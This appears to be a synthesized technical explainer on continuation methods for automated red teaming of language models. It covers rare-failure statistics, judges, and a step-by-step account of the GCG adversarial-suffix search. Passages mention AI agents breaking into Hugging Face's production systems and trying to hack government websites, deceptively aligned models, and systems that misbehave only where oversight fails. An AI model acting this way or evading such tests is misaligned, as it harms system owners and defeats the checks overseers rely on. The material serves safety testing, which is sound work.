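# Continuation methods for finding rare failure inputs in automated red teaming

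## Rare failures and the job of searching for them

Automated red teaming uses software to search for inputs that make a language model do something its developer does not want, such as giving dangerous instructions or breaking into a computer system. A continuation method first solves an easy version of the search problem, then gradually changes it into the hard version, starting each new search from the last solution. The easy version might use an earlier copy of the model with weaker safety training, and the hard version the model that people will use. Such methods are useful mainly for failures too rare for ordinary testing to find.

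### What the search works on

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt, it computes a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. The software around the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. If it always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding, or temperature 0), the same prompt should give the same response every time. At temperature 1, it samples each token according to the model's probabilities, so one prompt has a huge number of possible responses, most of them very improbable.

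A failure input is a prompt, or an addition to a prompt, that leads the model to produce the unwanted behaviour. Testers often keep the prompt fixed and search only over a short string of tokens at the end, called the suffix. The small models that Wu and Hilton (2024) studied in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, so even a suffix of just 20 tokens has more than 10⁹³ possibilities.

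A search through such a space needs some sign that it is getting closer to a failure, and the behaviour itself rarely provides one. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) point out in *PosteriorBench* that an agent either tries to hack a website or does not. A tester with access to the model's probabilities can instead use the target loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to a chosen response. Suppose the chosen response to a question about train times is the word "hibiscus", which the model splits into two tokens. If the model gives the first token a probability of 0.001 and the second, given the first, a probability of 0.5, the whole word has a probability of 0.0005 and a loss of 7.6. A change to the suffix that lowers the loss to 6.9 doubles the probability, although the word would probably still not appear in a hundred sampled responses.

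The target loss takes little compute to evaluate, because one pass through the model gives the probability of a whole chosen response, but it is only a proxy. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, warn that the probability of one particular output may not reflect how likely the model is to produce something useful to an attacker. A model can give the same help in many different words.

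A search also needs a judge, the rule or model that decides whether a response counts as a failure. The judge may be a text pattern, a person or a second language model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the judge from the criterion it stands in for, and either can be wrong. "The response contains the word hibiscus" is a precise criterion but would be a useless definition of harm. It makes a good practice target because nobody can dispute the verdict. Judges of real harm make mistakes, and their mistakes are uneven. In one of the paper's worked examples, two systems both fail half the time, but a judge that is right on 80% of responses from each reports failure rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other.

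False alarms are the bigger problem when failures are rare. If a failure occurs once in a million responses and the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand, the tester will have to review about a thousand false alarms for every real failure.

Red-teaming runs are usually summarized by the attack success rate, which is the share of test cases in which the search found an input that the judge counts as a failure. This rate means little without the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% by drawing 392 responses per request and keeping the most promising, while a rival scored 31% with a single response per request. A request that fails on 1% of tries has a 98% chance of failing at least once in 392 tries, so repetition alone can produce such a gap.

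A tester's options also depend on their access to the model. A tester who has the weights can compute logits, inspect internal activations and take gradients, which estimate how a small change to the input would change the loss. A tester with black-box access can only send prompts and read replies. That is enough to check whether an input causes a failure, but it may not be enough to find one that does. Irving, Bloom and Korbak (2025) presume in *Eliciting bad contexts* that a general method for finding such inputs would have to use the model's internals, and add that no such method works yet.

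### Three questions that sound alike

People who ask whether a model "can fail" may mean any of three things, and evidence about one can be almost useless for answering the others.

Testers may be asking whether a failure input exists. This is the worst-case question, and a single confirmed example settles it. The question is too easy if any input counts. A reader of Irving, Bloom and Korbak's post objected that enough optimisation over tokens will make any given model say almost anything, and Irving, Bloom and Korbak concede in the post that a model open to jailbreaks (prompts built to get round its refusals) may always have some context in which it behaves badly. The question becomes useful once the tester specifies which inputs count, such as suffixes of at most 20 tokens or text that a real user might write.

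Researchers may want to know how often a failure occurs under a stated distribution of inputs. If M is the model, C is a judge that returns 1 on a failure, and D is the distribution, this is Pr[C(M(x)) = 1] for a prompt x drawn from D, which is undefined until someone specifies D. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take D from real traffic at OpenAI by cutting past conversations off at a user's message and having the new model write the next reply. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, generate prompts from the token geometry of a second model. This makes the distribution reproducible and lets them compare models on equal terms, but they state that their probabilities do not estimate how common a failure is in use. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations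 Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a harm rate is a property of the model together with the procedure, scoring rule, threat model and sampling method, not of the model alone.

Another question is how often one fixed prompt fails when the model answers it repeatedly, which Jones and colleagues call the prompt's elicitation probability. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured it by sampling 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak attached, from each of five safety-trained models. Under greedy decoding, Olmo-3-7B gave a harmful answer to 0.3% of the requests, but 17.9% drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied at 1.6% under greedy decoding but reached 74.0% and 63.9% after 10,000 samples, so a single response per request understated the risk and hid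 the difference between the two models.

Two models can have the same average failure rate even if only one has an input worth searching for. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely prompts, and printing "hibiscus" counts as a failure. Model A prints it every time on one prompt and never on the rest. Model B prints it once in a thousand samples on every prompt. Averaged over prompts and samples, both fail at a rate of 0.001. Anyone who finds model A's failing prompt can make it fail at will. Model B is equally likely to fail on every prompt, so searching over the prompts is no better than sampling repeatedly.

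Jones and colleagues distinguish three summaries for this reason. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the prompts, which is 1 for model A and 0.001 for model B. Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold. At a threshold of one half, it is one in a thousand for A and zero for B. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each prompt gets one response, which is 100% for A and 63% for B. "Rare failure" can therefore mean a failure on very few inputs or a failure in very few samples from one input, and anyone reporting test results has to specify which they mean.

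### Why one in a million matters

A failure with probability one in a million per response should turn up about 100 times in 100 million responses. A test of 1,000 responses will miss it 99.9% of the time. This assumes that test responses are independent and come from the same mix of inputs as real use.

| Probability of failure per response | Expected failures in 100 million responses | Chance that 1,000 test samples show at least one |
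| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 | above 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.1% |

A hundred million responses is not a large number for a deployed model. Jones and colleagues write that typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day. OpenAI had more than a billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). One response to each user would produce about a thousand one-in-a-million failures.

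Some behaviours do damage even if they occur only once. Xun and colleagues open with two incidents from 2026. In one, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the other, agents on ordinary data-retrieval tasks tried to hack government websites.

Larger tests help less than one would hope. Kaur calculates how much a run with no failures on a benchmark of 520 prompts changes the odds that the harm rate is a given value rather than half that value. If the higher rate is one in a thousand, the run multiplies its odds by 0.77, a small change. If it is one in a hundred thousand, the factor is 0.997. If it is one in a hundred, the run cuts the odds about fourteenfold, so benchmarks of this size provide good evidence about common failures.

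OpenAI drew on about 1.3 million past conversations for its replay, but *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of measurement at roughly one failure in 200,000 messages. The company still uses red teaming to search for rarer failures. To collect about 500 examples of a behaviour with probability one in 100,000, Xun and colleagues had to plan for 50 million responses to a single prompt. This was feasible because the model was tiny and the responses stopped at 50 tokens.

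A directed search avoids this problem by looking where failures are likely instead of sampling representative inputs. One reproduced failure shows that the model is capable of the behaviour, a possibility that no number of clean samples could rule out. However, as Eshra and colleagues note, the search shows where and how a model fails but not how much of the input distribution causes failures. Measuring that probability also requires a rare-event estimator.

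### Who wants rare failures found

Much of the current interest in rare failures goes back to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* defines a catastrophic behaviour as one that must never occur in the real world. The common remedy is adversarial training, in which a red team looks for inputs that trigger the behaviour and the developer trains the model until those inputs no longer trigger it. ARC objects that users may come across inputs the red team never considered, or may search harder than it did.

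The Alignment Research Center's companion post, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, gives three situations in which estimating a very small probability would help. The model may meet far more inputs in use than it met in training. The mix of inputs may shift so that something very rare in training becomes common, as happens when users share a jailbreak. Or the model may be deceptively aligned, meaning that it behaves well while it believes it is in training and pursues other goals later. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

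The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly worries that a system that intends to subvert its overseers might act harmfully only in the very rare cases where oversight will predictably fail. *Probabilistic Methods*, part of AISI's research agenda, notes that small benchmarks cannot measure such cases directly. AISI calls for better estimation methods and asks whether Wu and Hilton's results could help solve the problem of eliciting bad contexts, which means constructing situations in which a model would misbehave. Progress on this problem is partial. In *ContextBench*, a benchmark of methods that edit a context until it triggers a chosen behaviour, the best existing methods struggled to trigger the behaviour while keeping the text fluent.

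Because failure inputs are sometimes impossible to find, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants ways to estimate the probability of failure without finding one, rather than a harder search. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, no feasible search will find an input that gives one particular hash, but anyone can estimate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with probability one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ draws to see it, but someone who knew the structure could estimate the probability of each condition separately, with about three million draws in all, and multiply the results.

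The argument is sound, and it limits what any search can prove when it finds no failures. Searching is still useful. In Wu and Hilton's own experiments on small transformers, methods that searched for inputs gave better estimates than methods that extrapolated from the model's internals. A developer who wants to repair a failure also usually needs an example of it.

### The order of the job

Before searching, the tester writes down what counts as a failure, which of the three questions the test should answer, what access the search has, which part of the prompt it may change and how the model will decode. The tester also checks the judge against hand-labelled responses at this stage, because the search could exploit the judge's mistakes.

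The tester next needs baselines to show whether a continuation method justifies its extra complexity. The obvious ones are repeated sampling and greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a search that uses gradients to help swap one token at a time. The tester then chooses a path by deciding whether to start with an easier model, text or target. During the run, it helps to log both the target loss and the judge's verdict at every step, since the loss can fall without the model producing the behaviour.

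The compute total has to include everything used on the easy problems. Xun and colleagues use a simple convention that others could copy. They count generating a response, scoring one, and taking a gradient on one as one inference each, and estimate that this is accurate to within a factor of two. They leave out calls to helper models, such as one that writes candidate prompts, and acknowledge that this favors methods that use such models.

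A red-teaming search can miss failures. ARC suggests treating a red team as a random process with a small chance of success, so a run that finds nothing is a single draw from that process. Repeating the run from different starting points shows how much its findings depend on luck, but the repeated runs will still miss any failure that none of those starting points leads to.

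## How path following works, and what changes when the unknown is text

Mathematicians developed continuation methods for equations whose unknowns are real numbers, and nearly all the theory assumes such unknowns. The methods exist because ordinary solvers can stall. A solver that accepts only steps that reduce the error may reach a point where the error is still above zero but every small change increases it. The NEOS Guide's *Homotopy Methods* presents continuation as a more reliable but usually slower way to reach a solution from an arbitrary starting point.

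A homotopy connects the easy problem to the hard one through a continuous family of problems H(x, λ) = 0, where x is the unknown and λ is the path parameter. The easy problem is at λ = 0 and the hard one is normally at λ = 1. The example below runs to λ = 3 to keep the numbers simple, and dividing λ by 3 gives the usual scale.

### Following a root

The example is the equation

x³ − 3x − λ = 0.

*Lectures on Numerical Methods In Bifurcation Problems* (Keller, 1986) uses a cubic that becomes this one for a particular choice of constants, where x is a population density at which growth and migration balance. At λ = 0 the equation factors into x(x² − 3) = 0, with roots at −√3, 0 and √3. Suppose a solver starts at x = −√3, about −1.732, and must find a root at λ = 3.

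If the root moves smoothly as λ changes, then H(x(λ), λ) stays at zero all along the path, so its derivative with respect to λ is zero too. By the chain rule,

H_x · dx/dλ + H_λ = 0, and therefore dx/dλ = −H_λ / H_x,

where H_x and H_λ are the partial derivatives of H. Timme (2019) calls this kind of equation the Davidenko differential equation. With many unknowns, H_x is a matrix and the division becomes the solution of a linear system. The implicit function theorem says when the formula is legitimate. As Doedel (2006), in *Numerical Analysis of Nonlinear Equations*, states it, if H_x is invertible at a solution and H is reasonably smooth, then exactly one branch of solutions passes through that point, and λ can serve as its coordinate nearby.

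In the example, H_λ = −1 and H_x = 3x² − 3, so dx/dλ = 1/(3x² − 3), which is 1/6 at x = −√3. The predictor step uses this slope to estimate that increasing λ by 0.6 moves the root by about 0.1, to −1.632. This straight-line estimate is slightly off because the true path curves, so x³ − 3x − 0.6 is −0.051 at the predicted point instead of zero.

The corrector step reduces the error while holding λ fixed. Newton's method replaces x with x − H/H_x, which here gives −1.622. The exact root is −1.6217, so one correction cuts the error from about 0.01 to 0.0001. The solver then repeats both steps from the new point.

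| λ | Predicted x | Corrected x | Slope dx/dλ at the corrected point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | | −1.732 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | −1.632 | −1.622 | 0.20 |
| 1.2 | −1.499 | −1.479 | 0.28 |
| 1.8 | −1.311 | −1.248 | 0.60 |
| 2.4 | −0.890 | none found | |

The predictor's error doubles and then triples although the steps in λ are equal, because the path bends more and more. Timme explains that a long step can put the prediction outside the region from which the corrector converges, while short steps make progress slow and require more computation. A common rule is to halve the step when the corrector fails and lengthen it after a few successes. The corrector can also converge to the wrong branch, which is harder to notice because the solver still returns a valid root.

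### Folds

Newton's method fails in the last row of the table because the branch has no root at λ = 2.4. The iterates go from −0.890 to −1.59, −1.23 and −0.85 without settling. The slope 1/(3x² − 3) grows without limit in magnitude as x approaches −1, where λ = 2, and the branch turns back there towards smaller λ. This point is a fold, where H_x = 0 but H_λ ≠ 0. The curve has a second fold at x = 1, λ = −2. The equation has three real roots between these two values of λ and one beyond them. Raising λ from 0 to 3 therefore cannot follow the path past the first fold, however small the steps.

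Keller's lectures introduce pseudo-arclength continuation to get past simple folds. It treats x and λ as two unknowns and measures progress along the curve instead of along the λ axis. Let (x₀, λ₀) be the current point and (a, b) a vector of length 1 that points along the curve there. The next point (x₁, λ₁) has to satisfy two equations:

H(x₁, λ₁) = 0

a(x₁ − x₀) + b(λ₁ − λ₀) = Δs

The second equation describes a line perpendicular to the direction of travel, at a distance Δs ahead. The corrector solves for the point where this line crosses the curve, so λ can fall as well as rise. Newton's method for the pair of equations divides by b·H_x − a·H_λ, which in the example is b(3x² − 3) + a. At the fold b = 0 and a = 1, so the solver divides by 1 instead of by zero, as the earlier method did.

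At the last good point in the table, (−1.248, 1.8), the curve's direction is (0.513, 0.858). A step of Δs = 0.3 gives the predicted point (−1.094, 2.058), and a few corrections move it to (−0.998, 2.000), just past the fold. The next step of the same length ends at (−0.701, 1.759), with λ already falling. A step of 0.6 from (−1.248, 1.8) would have been too long, because the perpendicular line would miss the nearby part of the curve.

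The solver now follows λ down through x = 0 to the second fold at λ = −2, turns again, passes x = √3 at λ = 0 and reaches λ = 3 at x ≈ 2.10. In all, λ moves 11 units for a net increase of 3. Timme notes that for systems of polynomial equations, one can avoid such detours by designing homotopies whose paths have no turning points.

### Minimising along the path

A red-teaming search lowers a loss, so it needs the version of continuation for minimisation. The same example serves. The function

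E(x, λ) = x⁴/4 − 3x²/2 − λx

has the derivative x³ − 3x − λ, so the roots above are the points where E is flat. The branches that contain −√3 and √3 are the bottoms of two valleys, and the branch between them is the top of the hill that separates them. At the fold the left valley merges with the hill and disappears.

A minimiser can continue where the root-follower got stuck. At λ = 2.4 the function slopes downhill from x = −1.248 to x = 2.04, so a search that takes small downhill steps reaches the minimum at 2.04 and follows it to 2.10 by λ = 3. Dunlavy and O'Leary (2005), in *Homotopy Optimization Methods for Global Optimization*, built their method on this behaviour. They choose an easy function f₀ with a known minimum, join it to the target f₁, for instance by (1 − λ)f₀ + λf₁, and raise λ in m steps, running an ordinary local minimiser from the previous answer at each step. The answers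 do not have to form one continuous path, so the method needs no special treatment of folds.

These methods guarantee only that the search ends at a local minimum of f₁. If the run in the example had stopped at λ = 1, the search would be in the left valley at x = −1.53, where E is −0.61, while E is −4.06 in the right valley at x = 1.88. The two valleys were equally deep at λ = 0, so the search started at a global minimum, but following that minimum led it to a value far above the lowest one.

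The stronger guarantee that Dunlavy and O'Leary cite requires f₁ to be three times continuously differentiable and convex, which rules out a second valley. If f₀ is half the squared distance to a starting point, then from almost every starting point a path of finite length leads to the global minimum. O'Leary's *An Example of a Homotopy* treats this case as a root-following problem, with the gradient of the convex function in place of H. Language-model losses are not convex, so the theorem does not apply to them.

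To improve the odds on nonconvex functions, Dunlavy and O'Leary keep several candidates at each value of λ, add randomly perturbed copies, minimise from all of them and discard the worst. Their analysis of a simplified version shows when the intermediate steps are worth having. Call the set of points from which the local minimiser reaches the global minimum its basin, and let V be the share of the search space that the basin occupies. If each step tries one random point, and a search that has entered the basin stays in it, the chance of success over several steps is

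1 − (1 − V₁)(1 − V₂) … (1 − Vₘ).

Suppose the basin fills 30% of the space at the first of five steps, then 20%, 10%, 5% and finally 1%. The chance of success is 53%, compared with 4.9% for five random starts on the final problem alone. If the basin fills 1% at every step, the two approaches have the same chance, so Dunlavy and O'Leary conclude that random search or annealing would then do as well. To do better than random search, the homotopy has to make the right basin larger on the easier problems.

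Their experiments show modest gains for the plain homotopy method. A standard minimiser failed on five of 35 test functions. Adding the homotopy solved one of the five and greatly improved another, but took 7,675 function evaluations, compared with 45 without it. On a function of 100 variables, local minimisation succeeded from 20% of random starting points. The plain homotopy method succeeded from 43% with four steps and 36% with eight, and the version with several candidates reached 98% with eight. However, the eight-step version needed about ten times as many function evaluations per success as local minimisation, so if one success was enough, restarting local minimisation would have been a better use of a fixed number of evaluations.

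The choice of easy problem also mattered. On a target with many ripples, Dunlavy and O'Leary compared an f₀ that had the same ripples with a plain quadratic. The quadratic did better as the number of ripples grew. Although the rippled f₀ resembled the target, its lowest point was far from the target's, so it sent the search to the wrong place.

### Smoothing the function

Gaussian smoothing creates an easy starting problem without special knowledge of the target. It replaces the value of f at each point with an average over the surrounding points, weighted by a bell curve of width σ. A wide bell curve blurs out the small valleys. The method minimises the blurred function, narrows the bell curve a little, minimises again starting from the previous answer, and repeats until σ = 0, which recovers the original function.

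For the function E at λ = 1 the averaging has an exact result. Apart from a constant, the smoothed function is

x⁴/4 − (3/2)(1 − σ²)x² − x.

At σ = 1 the middle term vanishes, and the function has a single minimum at x = 1. As σ shrinks to zero, this minimum moves continuously to x = 1.88, the global minimum that the previous method missed.

Smoothing works less well on narrow minima. If a valley is bell-shaped and the smoothing is ten times as wide, the valley's depth shrinks by a factor of about ten for each dimension, leaving about 10⁻²⁰ of the original depth in 20 dimensions. The search would probably move toward a broader valley instead, which is a drawback when the goal is to find rare failures.

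Mobahi and Fisher (2015), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Optimization by Gaussian Continuation*, give a bound on the final value. It has the form

f(x̂) ≤ w₁ f† + w₂ √α,

where x̂ is the point the method returns, f† is the minimum of the most heavily smoothed function, and the weights w₁ and w₂ do not depend on f. The number α, which they call the optimisation complexity, is large when f has a lot of fine, rapidly varying detail. One can calculate the bound without running the search if f is a sum of bell curves. It is still an upper limit on the loss and does not promise the global minimum.

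The bound also requires that the input be a vector of real numbers and that a continuous path of flat points lead from the smoothed problem to the original. Mobahi and Fisher assume that such a path exists, and mention that it is guaranteed if the determinant of the matrix of second derivatives is never zero along the way. In one dimension this is the condition H_x ≠ 0 again, so it excludes folds. In the companion paper *On the Link between Gaussian Homotopy Continuation and Convex Envelopes*, Mobahi and Fisher (2015) show that Gaussian smoothing is the best approximation of a certain simple kind to a process that turns any function into its convex envelope, the largest convex function that lies nowhere above it. They add that smoothing does not always produce a convex function.

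*On Graduated Optimization for Stochastic Non-Convex Problems* (2015) proves that a related algorithm reaches an approximate global minimum for one restricted family of nonconvex functions. The paper also criticises Mobahi and Fisher's analysis for offering no efficient way to compute or minimise the smoothed functions.

### Strings have no slope

When the unknown is a suffix, the derivation at the start of this section fails at its first step. The derivative dx/dλ describes an arbitrarily small movement of x, but the smallest possible change to a string is replacing one token. With a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, a 20-token suffix has 965,220 neighbours that differ in one position, and none is closer than the others in a sense that would let us define a derivative. The prediction step therefore has no tangent to follow, and Newton correction is impossible because it requires H_x, which is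 also undefined.

Token searches do use a gradient. They represent each token as a one-hot vector, a row of zeros with a single 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (2024) points out that computing the gradient implicitly extends these vectors to a continuous domain. The gradient describes how the loss would change if a tiny amount of another token were mixed in. Such a mixture is not a legal input, and the search uses the gradient to guess the effect of replacing the whole token.

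The definition of a homotopy still applies to text, but it excludes very little. A function is continuous if small enough changes to the input cause only small changes in the output. For strings, a small enough change is no change at all, so every function of a string is continuous. Suppose g(s) counts the tokens in a suffix s that are not "the", and L(s) is the target loss for the word "hibiscus". Then (1 − λ)g(s) + λL(s) is a valid homotopy. A suffix made up entirely of "the" solves the easy problem at λ = 0, but there is no reason to think it helps with the hard problem at λ = 1. Lazo, Jelodar and Razavi-Far (2026), in *LLM Security and Safety*, instead treat homotopy as a metaphor for gradual rewording and say that they need no formal topological model.

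A continuation method for text therefore keeps only the general structure of path following. The predictor reuses the old string unchanged. The corrector is a discrete search, such as one that tries token swaps and keeps the best. Step-size control adds intermediate problems where the old string stops working.

### The best string can jump

Take two suffixes, A and B, whose losses depend on λ as follows:

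loss of A = 0.2 + 0.8λ

loss of B = 0.9 − 0.5λ

Suppose every other suffix is worse throughout.

| λ | Loss of A | Loss of B | Better suffix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.90 | A |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.78 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.65 | A |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.53 | B |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 | B |

The lines cross at λ = 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54. Both losses and the lowest loss change continuously, but the string with the lowest loss changes abruptly at the crossing. A and B may share no tokens. If they are 20 tokens long and differ at every position, a search that swaps one token at a time has to pass through at least 19 intermediate strings between them, all of which may have a high loss.

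Smaller steps do not remove the jump. Steps of 0.001 would locate the crossing very precisely, but the search would still have to replace 20 tokens. Pseudo-arclength continuation does not help either, because it needs a connected curve around the fold, and no curve joins A to B. The global minimum can also jump in a continuous problem, as it did between the valleys of E at λ = 0, but each valley bottom moves gradually with λ, so a local method can at least follow the one it is in. With text, the best string stays the same until another string scores better, so there is no gradual movement to follow.

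We can still bound how long a string remains the best. Suppose no string's loss changes by more than K per unit of λ, and the best string's loss is lower than the next best's by a margin d. Over a step of length Δ, the best string's loss can rise by at most KΔ and any other string's can fall by at most KΔ, so the best string stays the best as long as Δ is below d/(2K). In the example, K is 0.8 and the margin at λ = 0 is 0.7, which rules out a change before about λ = 0.44. By the same reasoning, a string that was best before the step is at most 2KΔ worse than the best one after it, so a warm start from the true optimum is good for a short step. The shortfall accumulates over many steps if the search never finds the new best string. In the example, a search that kept A to the end would finish with a loss of 1.0, while the best string's loss would be 0.4.

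Testers seldom need the best string, which makes the task easier. In *Functional Homotopy*, Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues (2024) look only for a string whose loss is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, A qualifies up to λ = 0.625 and B qualifies from λ = 0.4 onwards. Both qualify between those values, so a search that keeps a pool of acceptable strings can move from A to B if it finds B before A fails. Dunlavy and O'Leary applied the same remedy to valleys.

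### A hardness theorem and its limits

Wang and colleagues also prove that finding the best input is NP-hard if one assumes nothing about the model. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly. No known algorithm solves all instances of such a problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. A 3-SAT formula consists of k clauses, each of which joins three true-or-false conditions with "or", and the question is whether some assignment of the variables satisfies every clause. Wang and colleagues turn any such formula into a small neural network:

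1. Each variable becomes an input that is 0 or 1. The condition "X is true" has the value x, and "X is false" has the value 1 − x.
2. For each clause the network adds the values of its three conditions and clips the sum to at most 1. The result is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it does not. Two standard units of a neural network are enough to do the clipping.
3. The network adds up the clauses and reverses the sign, so its output is minus the number of satisfied clauses.

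The output can reach −k exactly when the formula is satisfiable. For example, suppose the formula has two clauses, "X or Y or not Z" and "not X or Y or Z". If X and Z are true and Y is false, both clauses hold, so the output is −2. If only X is true, only the first clause holds, so the output is −1.

A language model can encode a 3-SAT formula if the target token's logit equals the number of clauses the input satisfies and all other logits are constant. The target loss then falls with each additional satisfied clause and reaches its lowest conceivable value only if some input satisfies the whole formula. A procedure that found the best input for every possible model would therefore also solve every 3-SAT problem.

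Wang and colleagues infer that an efficient search probably has to exploit some structure of the particular problem, and they offer continuation as a way to do so. Their inference follows from the theorem, but the case for continuation needs separate evidence because the theorem applies equally to all methods. Continuation cannot be efficient on every model, and neither can gradient-guided search or annealing. The hard instances are networks built to encode a formula, and training on text may never produce similar ones. The theorem also concerns how the work grows as inputs get longer, so it cannot be used to calculate the work needed to find a 20-token suffix on one particular model.

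Continuation can also fail on problems that are easy for other methods. For example, suppose a problem has 20 variables and a ring of 20 clauses, in which the first variable being true requires the second to be true, the second requires the third, and so on back to the first. Setting all the variables to false satisfies the ring. A slightly harder version adds one clause, which requires the first variable to be true. The only solution is then to set all 20 to true, so every variable has to change. A warm start from the old solution violates one clause, and no single flip reduces the number of violated clauses, so a search that accepts only improvements stops there. A solver that followed the implications round the ring would finish in 20 steps.

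The success of continuation on trained models therefore depends on how much good strings change from one problem in the chain to the next. Wang and colleagues' functional homotopy method, which steps from a weakened copy of a model back to the original, relies on copies one training update apart having similar solutions. A tester can check this during a run by measuring the old string's loss on the new problem before each search, which takes a single pass through the model, and counting the changed tokens afterwards. If the old string's loss is no better than an arbitrary string's, the warm start has not helped at that step.

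## The searches to beat: repeated sampling and greedy coordinate gradient

Repeated sampling is the simplest baseline for a continuation method, since the tester only has to send prompts and judge replies. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) also requires the model's weights. Papers from 2026 still use it as the standard search to improve on.

### What repeated sampling can show

Suppose each response is a failure with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n responses is

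(1 − p)ⁿ,

which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, this number has to fall to 0.05, so pn has to reach about 3 (the natural logarithm of 20). If p is 10⁻⁶, that takes about three million responses. A million responses would miss the failure 37% of the time.

The same equation gives an upper bound on p when a test finds no failures. If p were above 3/n, a run of n responses would have less than a 5% chance of containing no failures, so the tester can state with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/n. Three thousand responses without a failure give a bound of one in a thousand. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/n. If the run contains one failure, the 95% bound is 4.7/n, and with two failures it is 6.3/n.

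These bounds assume a judge that never misses a failure. If the judge catches only half of them, it detects failures at a rate of p/2, so the bound on p doubles to 6/n.

The bound holds only for the distribution that the tester sampled. Three million clean answers to questions about train times are good evidence about such questions, but the model might still fail every time someone adds a particular suffix. Sampling the same prompts repeatedly has a similar limit. If a tester draws 10,000 responses to each of 300 prompts and none of the three million is a failure, the average failure rate on those prompts is probably below one in a million. But the tester has seen only 300 prompts, and can therefore conclude only that about 1% (3/300) or fewer of new prompts from the same source fail often enough to show up in 10,000 samples.

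Testers can sample suffixes as well as responses. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) uses a baseline called RandomToken, which picks every token in the suffix at random, checks whether the model gives a wrong answer, and draws every token again if it does not. Llama-2, a 2023 model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, has about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens. If 256,000 random suffixes all fail to trigger a behaviour, the 3/n rule puts the share that trigger it below about one in 85,000, which means that about 10⁸⁵ suffixes could still trigger it.

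RandomToken makes no use of near misses, so it wastes many evaluations when the loss could guide the search. As an extreme example, suppose each of the 20 positions has one correct token, and the loss drops whenever any position gets its correct token. A search that tries every token at one position, keeps the best and moves on would need at most 640,000 evaluations, while random draws would need about 10⁹⁰. Real losses are harder to search because the effect of one token depends on the others, but most token searches still improve a string one swap at a time.

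### How GCG works

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced GCG in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Suppose the target is "hibiscus" and the suffix starts as 20 exclamation marks, the usual choice. With the paper's settings and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each step goes as follows:

1. GCG runs the model on the prompt and current suffix and computes the target loss for "hibiscus".
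2. A backward pass through the model gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector at each suffix position. The result is a table with 20 rows and 32,000 columns, one number for each possible token at each position.
3. In each row, GCG shortlists the 256 tokens with the most negative numbers. These are the tokens that should lower the loss most, according to the gradient. The 20 shortlists contain 5,120 swaps.
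4. GCG makes 512 copies of the suffix. In each copy it chooses a random position and puts in a random token from that position's shortlist.
5. It runs the model on all 512 copies and computes their real losses.
6. The copy with the lowest loss becomes the new suffix.

Greedy coordinate gradient uses the gradient only to shortlist swaps, then chooses among them by their actual loss. The gradient therefore does not have to be exact, and *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the computed gradient with a predicted one.

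In its last step, GCG takes the best of the 512 swaps without comparing it with the old suffix, even if all of them make the loss worse. The final suffix may be worse than an earlier one, so the tester should save the best found so far. Annealing deliberately accepts some worse strings, because this can help a search escape a local minimum.

For harmful requests, Zou and colleagues used as the target an opening sentence in which the model agrees and repeats the request, rather than a complete answer. A target of just "Sure" would be too easy to satisfy, because the suffix could instruct the model to ignore the request and tell a joke. The search works with any loss that has a gradient. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) replaced the target text with a pattern of internal activations and found suffixes that made small models answer in German, which is a good harmless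 test case.

A run of 500 GCG steps tests 256,000 of the 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes. Even testing all of the roughly 640,000 single-token swaps in one suffix would take as much computation as 1,250 steps, or two and a half runs.

If GCG finds nothing, the tester cannot use n = 256,000 in the 3/n rule, because the candidates are not independent draws from any distribution of inputs. They are all small variations on the 500 or so suffixes that the search passed through, and each depends on the losses of earlier ones.

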